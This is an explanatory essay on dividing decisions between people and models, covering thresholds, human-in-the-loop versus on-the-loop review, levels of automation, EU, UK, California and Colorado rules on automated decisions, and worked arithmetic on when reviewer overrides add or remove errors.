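# Human Review, Full Automation and Periodic Audit in AI Decisions

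## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a model

Insurers, banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices make decisions about individual people, such as whether to pay for an operation, grant a loan, interview an applicant or stop a benefit. Employees used to make nearly all of these decisions. Many organisations now hand some or all of the work to a model, a computer program that takes in the facts of a case and returns a prediction or a recommendation. Most current models learn patterns from past cases, but programs that apply fixed rules can also decide about people. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both. The company that makes a model is its developer. The organisation that uses it to decide about people is the deployer, and the deployer has to decide what its staff will still do.

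A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 requests a day from doctors who want it to pay for a treatment. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The insurer's model gets 2 percent of the requests wrong, or 200 a day. A careful review by a person takes 10 minutes, so one reviewer can complete 36 cases in six hours, which leaves some time in the day for phone calls and breaks.

The reference standard is the judgement or later outcome that determines whether a decision counts as right or wrong. For the insurer, it might be the verdict of a panel of specialists who read the whole file without time pressure. The example assumes that 200 decisions are wrong, but a real insurer would have to find out how many are.

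### From a case to a score to a decision

A model of this kind usually produces a number, which then has to be turned into a yes or a no. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page for beginners in machine learning, uses the example of a spam filter that gives each email a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the email is spam. Someone has to pick a threshold, a cut-off above which the program acts. If one email gets 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

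For the insurer, the number is the estimated probability that a request meets the terms of the patient's policy. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for every combination of known facts, the share of people with those facts for whom the answer is yes. A score of 0.8 would then mean that about 80 of 100 requests with the same recorded facts deserve approval. Nothing in the records distinguishes the other 20, so even an ideal score leaves mistakes. Real scores only approximate the table, because nobody has enough past cases to fill in every row.

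Some scores are much cruder. The body mass index is a person's weight divided by the square of their height. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is deciding with a score and a threshold. The index runs too high for tall people, so the rule makes more errors for them than for others.

Once the insurer has a threshold, each request can end in one of four ways.

| | Request meets the policy's terms | Request does not meet them |
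|---|---|---|
| **Insurer approves** | Correct approval | Wrong approval: the insurer pays for care it did not owe, and other customers share the bill through their premiums |
| **Insurer denies** | Wrong denial: the patient waits, pays, appeals or goes without | Correct denial |

Wrong approvals and wrong denials harm different people, which affects where the threshold should go. Let p be the score, read as the probability that a request meets the policy's terms, A the harm of a wrong approval and D the harm of a wrong denial. Approving a request has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A and denying it has an expected harm of p × D, so approval does less expected harm when p is greater than A / (A + D). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, which is the standard case in *Classification*. If a wrong denial does four times as much harm as a wrong approval, the threshold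 drops to 0.2. An insurer that thought mainly of its own money might put the harm of a wrong denial at a quarter of the harm of a wrong approval. Its threshold would then be 0.8, and it would turn away a patient whose request had a 70 percent chance of being justified.

The model supplies p. People have to supply A and D, and they do so for every future case at once, usually without writing the two numbers down. Lecture slides from Princeton describe a version of this problem in court decisions to detain defendants. A court can err by detaining someone who would not have committed another crime or by releasing someone who goes on to commit one. The slides also cover cases where capacity sets the threshold. A city with 20 housing vouchers ranks the applicants by risk and takes the top 20, so the cut-off is the twentieth person's score.

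Raising a model's threshold for approval leads to fewer wrong approvals and more wrong denials, and lowering it does the opposite. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. The insurer's model would be 98 percent accurate whether its 200 daily errors were 150 wrong denials and 50 wrong approvals or the reverse. If only 2 percent of requests failed the policy's terms, a program that approved everything would also be 98 percent accurate.

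### Who acts on the score

In the first arrangement, the insurer uses the model as an assistive tool. The model scores a request or recommends a decision, and a person makes the final decision. A reviewer opens each request, sees the recommendation next to the medical file, and approves or denies it. This is per-decision review, in which a person examines an individual case. There is a human in the loop when no decision can take effect until a person has approved or changed it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a test for this, which is whether a decision would still be made if the person were removed. If not, the person is in the loop.

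A reviewer overrides the model by departing from its recommendation. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct, and the false override rate is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. At the insurer, the model makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions a day, so a one-point rise in the catch rate corrects two more cases, while a one-point rise in the false override rate spoils 98 more.

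In the second arrangement, usually called "human on the loop", the system acts unless someone stops it. The insurer might release its decisions at six every evening, while a nurse watches the list during the day and pulls out anything that looks odd. Baum and Laux compare a person in this position to a switch. If the nurse looks at a decision and leaves it alone, that decision is the same as it would have been with nobody watching. Baum and Laux add that watching still has a point, because the nurse would have resisted a bad decision. How often the nurse really would depends on how closely they look, and people tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, which is known as automation bias.

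The third arrangement is full automation, in which a decision takes effect without any person judging the individual case. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes an employer whose software scans résumés for certain terms and video interviews for signs of personality, then rejects applicants who fall short. Humans are off the loop if nobody reviews the process or its results.

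Few deployers would want to leave decisions entirely to the model, and they can bring people back in afterwards through appeals or periodic audits. In an appeal, a person looks again at a single case because the patient or applicant has objected. A periodic audit is a scheduled check of a sample of past decisions, made to judge and correct the system that produced them. An appeal can help only the patient who files it, while an audit might lead the insurer to move its threshold or retrain its model, which helps later patients. An audit can also detect drift, a change over time in the cases or the system that alters the error rate. Baum and Laux count the auditor as a person on the loop, with a delay, and they draw the line at whether the person can step in before the particular decision takes effect. If an insurer held back each day's decisions until someone had checked a batch of them, that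 person could still step in, as the nurse can, however long the check took. The EDPS thinks the last moment before a decision takes effect is the most important for oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm.

Deployers also mix the arrangements. In selective review, they send only some cases to a person, chosen by risk, uncertainty or type of outcome. The insurer could let its model approve requests alone but require a doctor to sign every denial. The doctor could then catch wrong denials but not wrong approvals.

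### Levels of automation

These distinctions go back to work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator at the surface could control the arms and sensors of a remote vehicle, and how much of the job to give to a computer. They listed ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. The table follows the version researchers were using by 2000, but combines neighbouring levels and adds the insurer's equivalents.

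| Level | What the computer does | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A reviewer reads the file unaided |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | The reviewer sees a recommendation and decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | One click sends the model's letter |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out at six unless the nurse stops it |
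| 7–9 | Acts, then reports always, on request, or when its program calls for it | Staff learn of the decision afterwards, or perhaps not |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people altogether | Nobody at the insurer can step in |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a job into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the insurer, these are collecting the medical records, scoring the request, deciding, and sending the letter or the payment. A company could fully automate the first two and the last while a doctor made the decision. The paper's criteria for how far to automate include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

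The list spread well beyond undersea work. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a table of levels, and the Society of Automotive Engineers built its six levels for self-driving cars along similar lines. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the descriptions. One weakness of the list is that it presents all its steps as equal. Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is different in kind from the others. If the reviewer goes home early, none of the model's pending decisions take effect at level 5, but all of them do at level 6. An insurer that moved from level 5 to level 6 might describe the change as a small gain in efficiency, but the model's decision about a patient would now take effect even if the reviewer missed an email or was off sick.

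### Judging cases and controlling the system

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes, so more automation need not mean less control. A surgical robot is highly automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. An airbag is also highly automated, but it leaves the driver no control because there is no time to act, so its safety has to come from careful design, testing and monitoring of airbags in use. Shneiderman warns about the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could push the nose down by itself. The manual did not mention the software, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch it off, so having two qualified pilots at the controls did not ensure human control.

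The same distinction helps with "human in the loop", which can mean that a person judges each case or that a person controls the system. Controlling the system means being able to see how it performs across many cases and to change its threshold, correct it or shut it down. At the insurer, a junior reviewer may judge cases, signing all 36 of the day's files, without any access to the model's error rate or any say over its threshold. The medical director may never open a file but still controls the system, because the director can read the monthly audit and lower the threshold for approval from 0.5 to 0.2. An organisation can have either kind of involvement, both or neither.

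*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the confusion to the word "loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting anything back. In an engineer's control loop, readings come in from the sensors and instructions go back out to the machine. A company that says it has a human in the loop may mean either, and listeners tend to assume the more reassuring one. The paper proposes dropping the metaphor for decision systems. That seems too strict, because the narrow sense, a person who must approve or change each decision, is clear enough to be useful. But Crootof and colleagues deliberately use the phrase more widely, for any individual involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would place on the loop and people who are in no position to do the job well. They explain that lawmakers tend to think this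 way, but consider the approach misleading because focusing on one decision hides the people who chose the training data, set the threshold and evaluated the results.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is described. Crootof and colleagues use the example of an elevator. If its task is to move to the requested floor, it has run without a human in the loop since the last operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop on every ride. Baum and Laux make a similar point with a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver must approve each lane change and can veto the route. The driver is too slow to do either for emergency braking, but may still be able to adjust beforehand how readily the brakes come on. The insurer's threshold is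 a similar setting, and whoever sets it influences 10,000 decisions before the day's first request arrives.

A signature on every file is therefore weak evidence of control. Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for someone prepared and placed to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" all day without real judgement does not qualify. Sometimes the reviewer who signs the files is also the only person available to watch the model. Baum and Laux see a conflict there, since reviewers are badly placed to criticise output made up of their own approvals. They recommend that someone else, further from the files, review the overall pattern of decisions.

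## When an assisted decision counts as an automated one

When an insurer uses a model to assess claims and a doctor signs every denial, it may be unclear whether the doctor or the model made the decision. This matters legally because several jurisdictions give people extra rights when a computer makes a decision about them, such as a warning, an explanation or a new decision by a person. If a signature were enough to make the decision human, the insurer could avoid these duties by paying someone to sign without reviewing the claims.

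A doctor who must click to sign any denial before it takes effect passes Baum and Laux's test for a human in the loop, no matter how little the doctor reads, so the test does not settle whether the decision counts as automated. The insurer could collect the same signature in at least five ways.

| Case | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| **Sealed score** | Reads the medical file and records a final decision. The software shows the model's score afterwards, for quality checks only |
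| **Second look** | Reads the file and records a decision, then sees the score and may change the decision |
| **Score beside the file** | Sees the model's recommendation, reads the file for ten minutes, then decides |
| **Summary only** | Sees the recommendation and a short summary by the model, spends under a minute and almost never opens the file |
| **Batch** | Sees a list of 100 recommended denials and approves them all with one click |

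A careful review of the 100 files in the batch would take almost 17 hours. Sealing the score works only if doctors receive a mixture of requests. If the software sent them only the requests that the model recommended denying, they would know the recommendation as soon as a file arrived.

How much work the doctor did and how much the model's output affected the result are separate questions. A doctor who has the score alongside the file may read everything, and the recommendation may still tip a close decision. In its comments on Colorado's law, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, lists separately whether the human review is meaningful and whether the output is one input or settles the matter. Lawmakers in the EU, the UK and California look mainly at the person's work, while Colorado's look first at the effect of the output.

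Results alone are poor evidence on either question. The model is right 98 percent of the time, so a doctor who caught every error and changed nothing else would agree with it 98 percent of the time, while a doctor who never looked would always agree. If errors turn up at random, a day's 36 files contain no error on about 48 percent of days (0.98 to the power of 36), and on those days the first doctor would also sign every recommendation. Over 20 working days, or 720 files, the first doctor would override the model about 14 times, so a month without an override would be strong evidence that a doctor was catching nothing.

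### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Medical data needs a stronger justification, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not a person takes the final decision.

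Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines thus reject a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude all five cases, even the batch, because a person clicks. Under the guidelines, the batch is clearly an automated decision. The summary-only case probably is too, because the doctor has the authority to disagree but has not looked at the data that would give a reason to. The other three are human decisions.

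The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in an April 2023 ruling on the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because members of its risk team had investigated each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

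The insurer, too, would have to show what the doctors did with the files, and a database entry reading "reviewed by" and a name would prove very little. The ruling also suggests that hearing from the person affected counts in the company's favour, but none of the five cases includes this step.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract with the person. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes the figure to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, and SCHUFA would explain its method only in outline. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The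 German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a customer could not get an explanation from the credit agency SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything, or from the bank, which would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closes this gap by treating the score as the decision, made by SCHUFA.

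If the insurer buys its scores from an outside developer and its doctors deny nearly every request with a low score, then after SCHUFA the developer may itself be making automated decisions about patients, even though a doctor signs each letter. The ruling is harder to apply when the doctor reviews the patient's file as well as the score. A careful doctor who agrees with a good model 98 percent of the time could appear to be drawing strongly on it. The court gave no percentage and did not need one, since nobody had argued that the lenders were reaching the same answers through their own research. A sensible way to apply the ruling would be to ask whether the doctor had other grounds for the decision and would have noticed if the score had been wrong. It is less certain whether the ruling covers a model that the insurer builds for itself, because one company then holds all the information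 and the gap in legal protection that concerned the court does not arise.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new text would list the situations in which a company may make solely automated decisions. It would also clarify that a company can rely on a contract to justify such a decision even if a person could have made it. Because the text keeps the word "solely", it would not move the boundary between assisted and automated decisions. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both agree.

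The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using automated analysis to evaluate a person. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The five cases would probably be decided the same way as in the EU, although the reference to profiling gives a patient an extra argument when the doctor's reasons closely follow the model's.

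The UK act changes the rules for solely automated decisions more than it changes which decisions count as solely automated. British companies can now make most of these decisions without an exception, as long as they inform people and let them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health records. The rules a British insurer must follow therefore still depend heavily on whether its doctors are meaningfully involved.

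### "Replace or substantially replace" in California

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this happens when a business uses the system's output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

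The regulations take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, and they cover health care services but not insurance, so they might not apply to a Californian insurer. The three conditions can still be applied to the five cases by imagining a covered business in the insurer's place. The batch case fails the second condition because nobody has analysed anything. The summary-only case probably fails it too, though a business could argue that the summary is the "other relevant information". But the model also wrote the summary, so a mistake in reading the medical file could appear in both the recommendation and the summary. The remaining three cases satisfy all the conditions, so the regulations would not apply to them.

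According to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, a business that substantially replaces its decision-makers with an automated system must tell people beforehand that it will use the system, let them opt out and, on request, explain how the system reached its output and what part the output played in the decision. It must also carry out a risk assessment. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A business with adequate human involvement has none of these duties, which gives it a reason to improve its reviews but also to overstate how thorough they are.

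### "Materially influence" in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly set the threshold much lower in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026 and takes effect on the same day as California's regulations. The law covers technology used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person in areas such as employment, housing, lending, health care, public benefits and insurance, and it specifically names claims adjudication. A deployer's duties begin when the output "materially influences" the decision, which means that it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending.

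The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. It adds that in most situations the tool's output will be more than trivial, because otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool.

The act excludes some ordinary software, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. The exclusion for summaries is risky because a doctor may deny a request if the tool leaves a crucial test result out of its summary, just as they might if the tool had given the request a low score.

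A patient can't see whether a score influenced a doctor, and the doctor may not know either. Colorado's Department of Law addressed this by including a presumption in the rules that implement the act. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, put forward two versions. Under the stricter one, a factor was minimal only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and evidence against influence included a judgement the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the output. Under the looser one, a factor could be minimal if other information played a significantly larger role, and a company could rely on a substantial, independent review by a qualified person. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the looser version would make it easier for companies to place their existing tools outside the act.

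The department adopted its final text on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026) quotes Rule 6.2 in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In the August drafts, the presumption applied only if the decision also agreed with the output. Staney does not list that condition for the adopted rule, under which a deployer can offer disagreement with the output as one kind of evidence against the presumption.

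The deployer can also show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, expertise and reasonably necessary time to do so. This list mostly resembles the looser August version, but adds the condition about time. In Rule 6.3's example, a hiring manager reads each candidate's work samples, interviews everyone and also sees an AI score. The rules still presume that the score influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption this way.

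At the insurer, the presumption does not apply to the sealed score because nobody sees it until the decision is final. It applies to the second look, but the doctor's first recorded decision is good evidence of independence if the doctor kept to it. If the doctor switched to the model's answer, the insurer would struggle to argue that the score had no effect. When the score sits beside the file, the insurer has to produce evidence that the doctor read the file and had time to do so. It has no such evidence in the summary-only and batch cases.

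No court has applied California's or Colorado's wording to cases like these, so the table uses the most natural reading and ignores exemptions for particular companies or types of data.

| Case | EU and UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sealed score** | Human decision | Human decision | Outside the act |
| **Second look** | Human decision | Human decision | Presumed influence, which the insurer can rebut if the doctor kept the first decision |
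| **Score beside the file** | Human decision, unless the doctor in practice follows the score | Human decision | Presumed influence, which the insurer can rebut with evidence of the review |
| **Summary only** | Probably automated | Probably automated | Inside the act |
| **Batch** | Automated | Automated | Inside the act |

Ranking raises a further problem because some applicants may get no human review even when others are reviewed carefully. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that receives several hundred applications, ranks them by software and mainly interviews those at the top. The firm says that the ranking may count as a material influence even though a manager makes the final choice. If the manager reads the top 20 files carefully and never opens the rest, a person has decided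 about those 20 applicants, but the software has in effect rejected everyone else. Those rejections would probably also count as automated under the European and Californian tests.

### What Colorado's act requires

The rebuttal concerns an individual decision, but the insurer must give notice before it uses the model, when it cannot know that every doctor will read every file properly. The cautious course is to notify everyone, which isn't expensive because the act accepts a prominent public notice where people deal with the company. If the model influences a denial, the insurer then has 30 days to describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. The patient can ask for "meaningful human review" and can have incorrect personal data corrected, but not predictions or scores.

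In California, a person's involvement can take a decision outside the regulations, while Colorado's act defines meaningful human review as something a patient can request after a denial. The deployer must appoint a reviewer with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand that output, including its intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it, but doesn't have to see source code or model weights.

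The hardest condition to check is that the reviewer does not default to the output, because a reviewer who agrees with the model after careful thought reaches the same result as one who gave it no thought. The adopted rules partly address this. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review, and the deployer has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review. A patient who needs an urgent operation could hardly wait 45 days, so an ordinary appeal would matter more for many medical denials.

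The right to a review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists factors in the adopted rules, including the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review has to support its decision with specific evidence. The insurer would struggle to do so. If it denied 1,000 requests a day and one patient in 20 asked for a review, the 50 daily reviews would occupy fewer than two reviewers, and a wrong denial could do serious harm. A small employer with several thousand applicants for one job might make a better case, though the applicants would still lose their chance of a review.

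The act replaced a 2024 law that targeted discrimination by high-risk AI systems but never took effect. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, legislators removed the requirements for impact assessments, a risk management policy, and reports to the attorney general about known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers must still keep records for three years, and developers must still tell them about a system's known limitations. But legislators dropped duties that would have made a deployer examine its system as a whole, and kept rights that individuals use one case at a time. If the insurer's model wrongly denied 150 requests a day and 10 of those patients asked for a review, the other 140 denials could stand without anyone at the insurer having to look for a pattern.

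The rules will become final 20 days after publication, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay or prevent enforcement. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. The presumption only helps to decide whether the act applies, not whether the deployer discriminated against anyone.

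### How low the threshold should be

Industry groups object that Colorado treats ordinary help as automation. A trade association for technology companies told the state that its threshold was significantly lower than California's (CCIA, 2026). It asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the act as long as a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow its presumption to match the statute. Critics in California had earlier argued that a broad definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and software that merely assists people, and the National Law Review reports that the final regulations were narrower as a result.

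The objection has some force when the doctor sees the score alongside the file. Even though the doctor has read everything and made a real decision, the insurer still has to prove it. That costs money, and companies might respond by withholding useful scores from their staff. Notices could also become so common that people stop reading them. The complaint about calculators is weaker in Colorado, because the state's act excludes them by name.

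CCIA's proposal goes too far in the other direction, because authority is the easiest condition to satisfy. The doctor who clicks through the batch has full authority to open every file. If formal authority were enough, the insurer could avoid all its duties by giving that doctor the power to say no, and it would have no reason to give the doctor time to review the files. California's test is better because the reviewer must also analyse the output and other relevant information. But a business first applies the test to itself, and a patient who never receives a notice has no reason to question the result. Uber had told a court that its staff investigated each case, and it took an appeal to establish how little those investigations involved.

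Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that the two sides at Colorado's October hearing disagreed most about cases in which the output and an independent review lead to the same answer. Some speakers wanted the state to look at how far the decision-maker had relied on the output, while others supported the presumption. They differed partly over who should have to prove what. The deployer holds the logs, staffing records and training materials, while the patient has only a letter, so it seems right that the deployer should bear the burden of proof. If its reviews are real, it should have little trouble producing the evidence.

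A low threshold does not make up for weak duties, however. California covers far fewer systems than Colorado but requires a risk assessment for each significant use. Colorado has not required any assessment of the system since its 2026 act. A law could combine Colorado's presumption with California's risk assessment.

The presumption's value will depend on what evidence the attorney general accepts. A company that once wrote token approvals can also write token justifications, and it can easily paste in a sentence saying that the doctor considered the whole file. Records that staff create as they work are harder to fake, such as whether the file was open, for how long, and how often the doctor departed from the model over several months. If a doctor had opened 30 of 720 files and never overridden a recommendation, the insurer could hardly claim that the doctor had independently reviewed the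 other 690.

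## Whether a human final say makes decisions more accurate

A doctor can read every file carefully, satisfy the strictest of these laws and still leave the insurer with more errors than its model would have made alone. The claim that a human final say improves accuracy can mean two things. It can mean that a person decides better with the model than without it, which *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls augmentation. It can also mean that the person and the model together decide better than either could alone, which the paper calls synergy.

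A hospital that will always have a doctor make the diagnosis needs to know only about augmentation, meaning whether doctors are more accurate with the model's advice than without it. The insurer has a model that could decide by itself and wants to know whether paying reviewers would reduce errors. A trial in which doctors improve after seeing a model's advice doesn't answer the insurer's question, because the model alone might have been more accurate than the doctors using it.

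### The break-even condition

Let e be the model's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate and f their false override rate. In an average case, the model alone makes e errors. Reviewers remove e × c of them and add (1 − e) × f new ones by changing decisions that were correct. The error rate after review is e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f, which is lower than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers are careful, catching 80 percent of the model's errors and wrongly overriding 1 percent of its correct decisions. Each day they correct 160 of its 200 errors and wrongly override 98 of its 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 138 errors, 40 made by the model and 98 by the reviewers.

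The insurer then buys a better model, which gets only 1 percent of requests wrong. The same reviewers now correct 80 of 100 errors and spoil 99 of 9,900 correct decisions, so review raises the number of errors from 100 to 119. They review as well as before, but there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
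|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 98 | 138 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 119 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | about 100 | about 110 |

For these reviewers, the break-even point is a model error rate of f / (c + f), or about 1.2 percent. Below that rate, the insurer would make fewer errors without review. For review not to increase total errors, the catch rate must be at least 49 times the false override rate when the model is wrong 2 percent of the time, and 99 times when it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

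In a yes-or-no decision, each correct override removes an error and each incorrect one adds an error, so review reduces errors only if more than half of overrides are correct. With the old model, 160 of the reviewers' 258 daily overrides were correct, or 62 percent. With the new one, 80 of 179 are, or 45 percent. The insurer can check the share of correct overrides cheaply by sending only the overridden files to its panel of specialists, although that will not reveal the errors that reviewers missed.

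The formula also applies to a doctor who ignores the model. If that doctor gets a share h of cases wrong, whatever the model decided, the catch rate is 1 − h and the false override rate is h, so the condition reduces to h < e. A doctor who ignores the model and is wrong 5 percent of the time would turn its 200 errors into 500. Doctors who are less accurate than the model can still improve on it, but only if they defer to it in most cases and override it when they have an unusually good reason. The 1 percent false override rate in the example already assumes that doctors rarely override correct decisions.

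So far every error has counted the same, but a wrong denial may do four times as much harm as a wrong approval. Suppose the better model's 100 errors are 75 wrong denials and 25 wrong approvals. If a wrong approval counts as one unit of harm and a wrong denial as four, the model's errors cause 325 units. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of each kind leave 65 units. If all 99 of their wrong overrides turn correct denials into approvals, the total is 164 units, about half what the model alone would cause. If all 99 turn correct approvals into denials, the total is 461. The insurer makes 119 errors either way, so it needs to know which kind of error its reviewers tend to make.

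### Experiments up to mid-2023

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes. To compare tasks with different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

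In these studies, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. They did not show synergy, because they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, an average pair would rank at about the 41st percentile of the stronger partner's results.

The average combines two opposite results. On tasks where people alone did better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but on tasks where the AI alone did better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show this contrast, with the same interface and a model that was right 73 percent of the time on each.

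| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People's changes to the model's answers produced a net gain of 17 correct answers per 100 birds, but a net loss of four per 100 hotel reviews. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered a great deal because people made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied.

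Showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer are popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference on average. The kind of task did matter. Human-AI pairs lost accuracy when choosing among fixed options, as the insurer's reviewers do (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when writing or drawing something, but that result rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance.

These results are dated because the models are from mid-2023 or earlier, and the average depends on which tasks researchers chose. The pattern by relative strength is likely to last longer than the average. As models improve, AI becomes stronger than people on more tasks, and on those tasks giving a person the final say has tended to reduce accuracy.

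Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments were unfair to people. They reviewed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases without practice and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 studies had any condition that gave people this feedback, which people need to work out when the model is reliable.

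Pairs with feedback had a g of 0.12 and pairs without it had −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out afterwards whether they were good. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

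Claims reviewers get little feedback on their decisions, much like participants in the studies without feedback. Patients have no reason to complain about a wrong approval, and a doctor who signs a wrong denial learns of it only if the patient appeals and someone passes on the result. The insurer could provide feedback by sending each doctor the specialist panel's verdicts on any of their decisions it checked. Nobody has shown how much this would improve their accuracy.

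### Judges who override an algorithm

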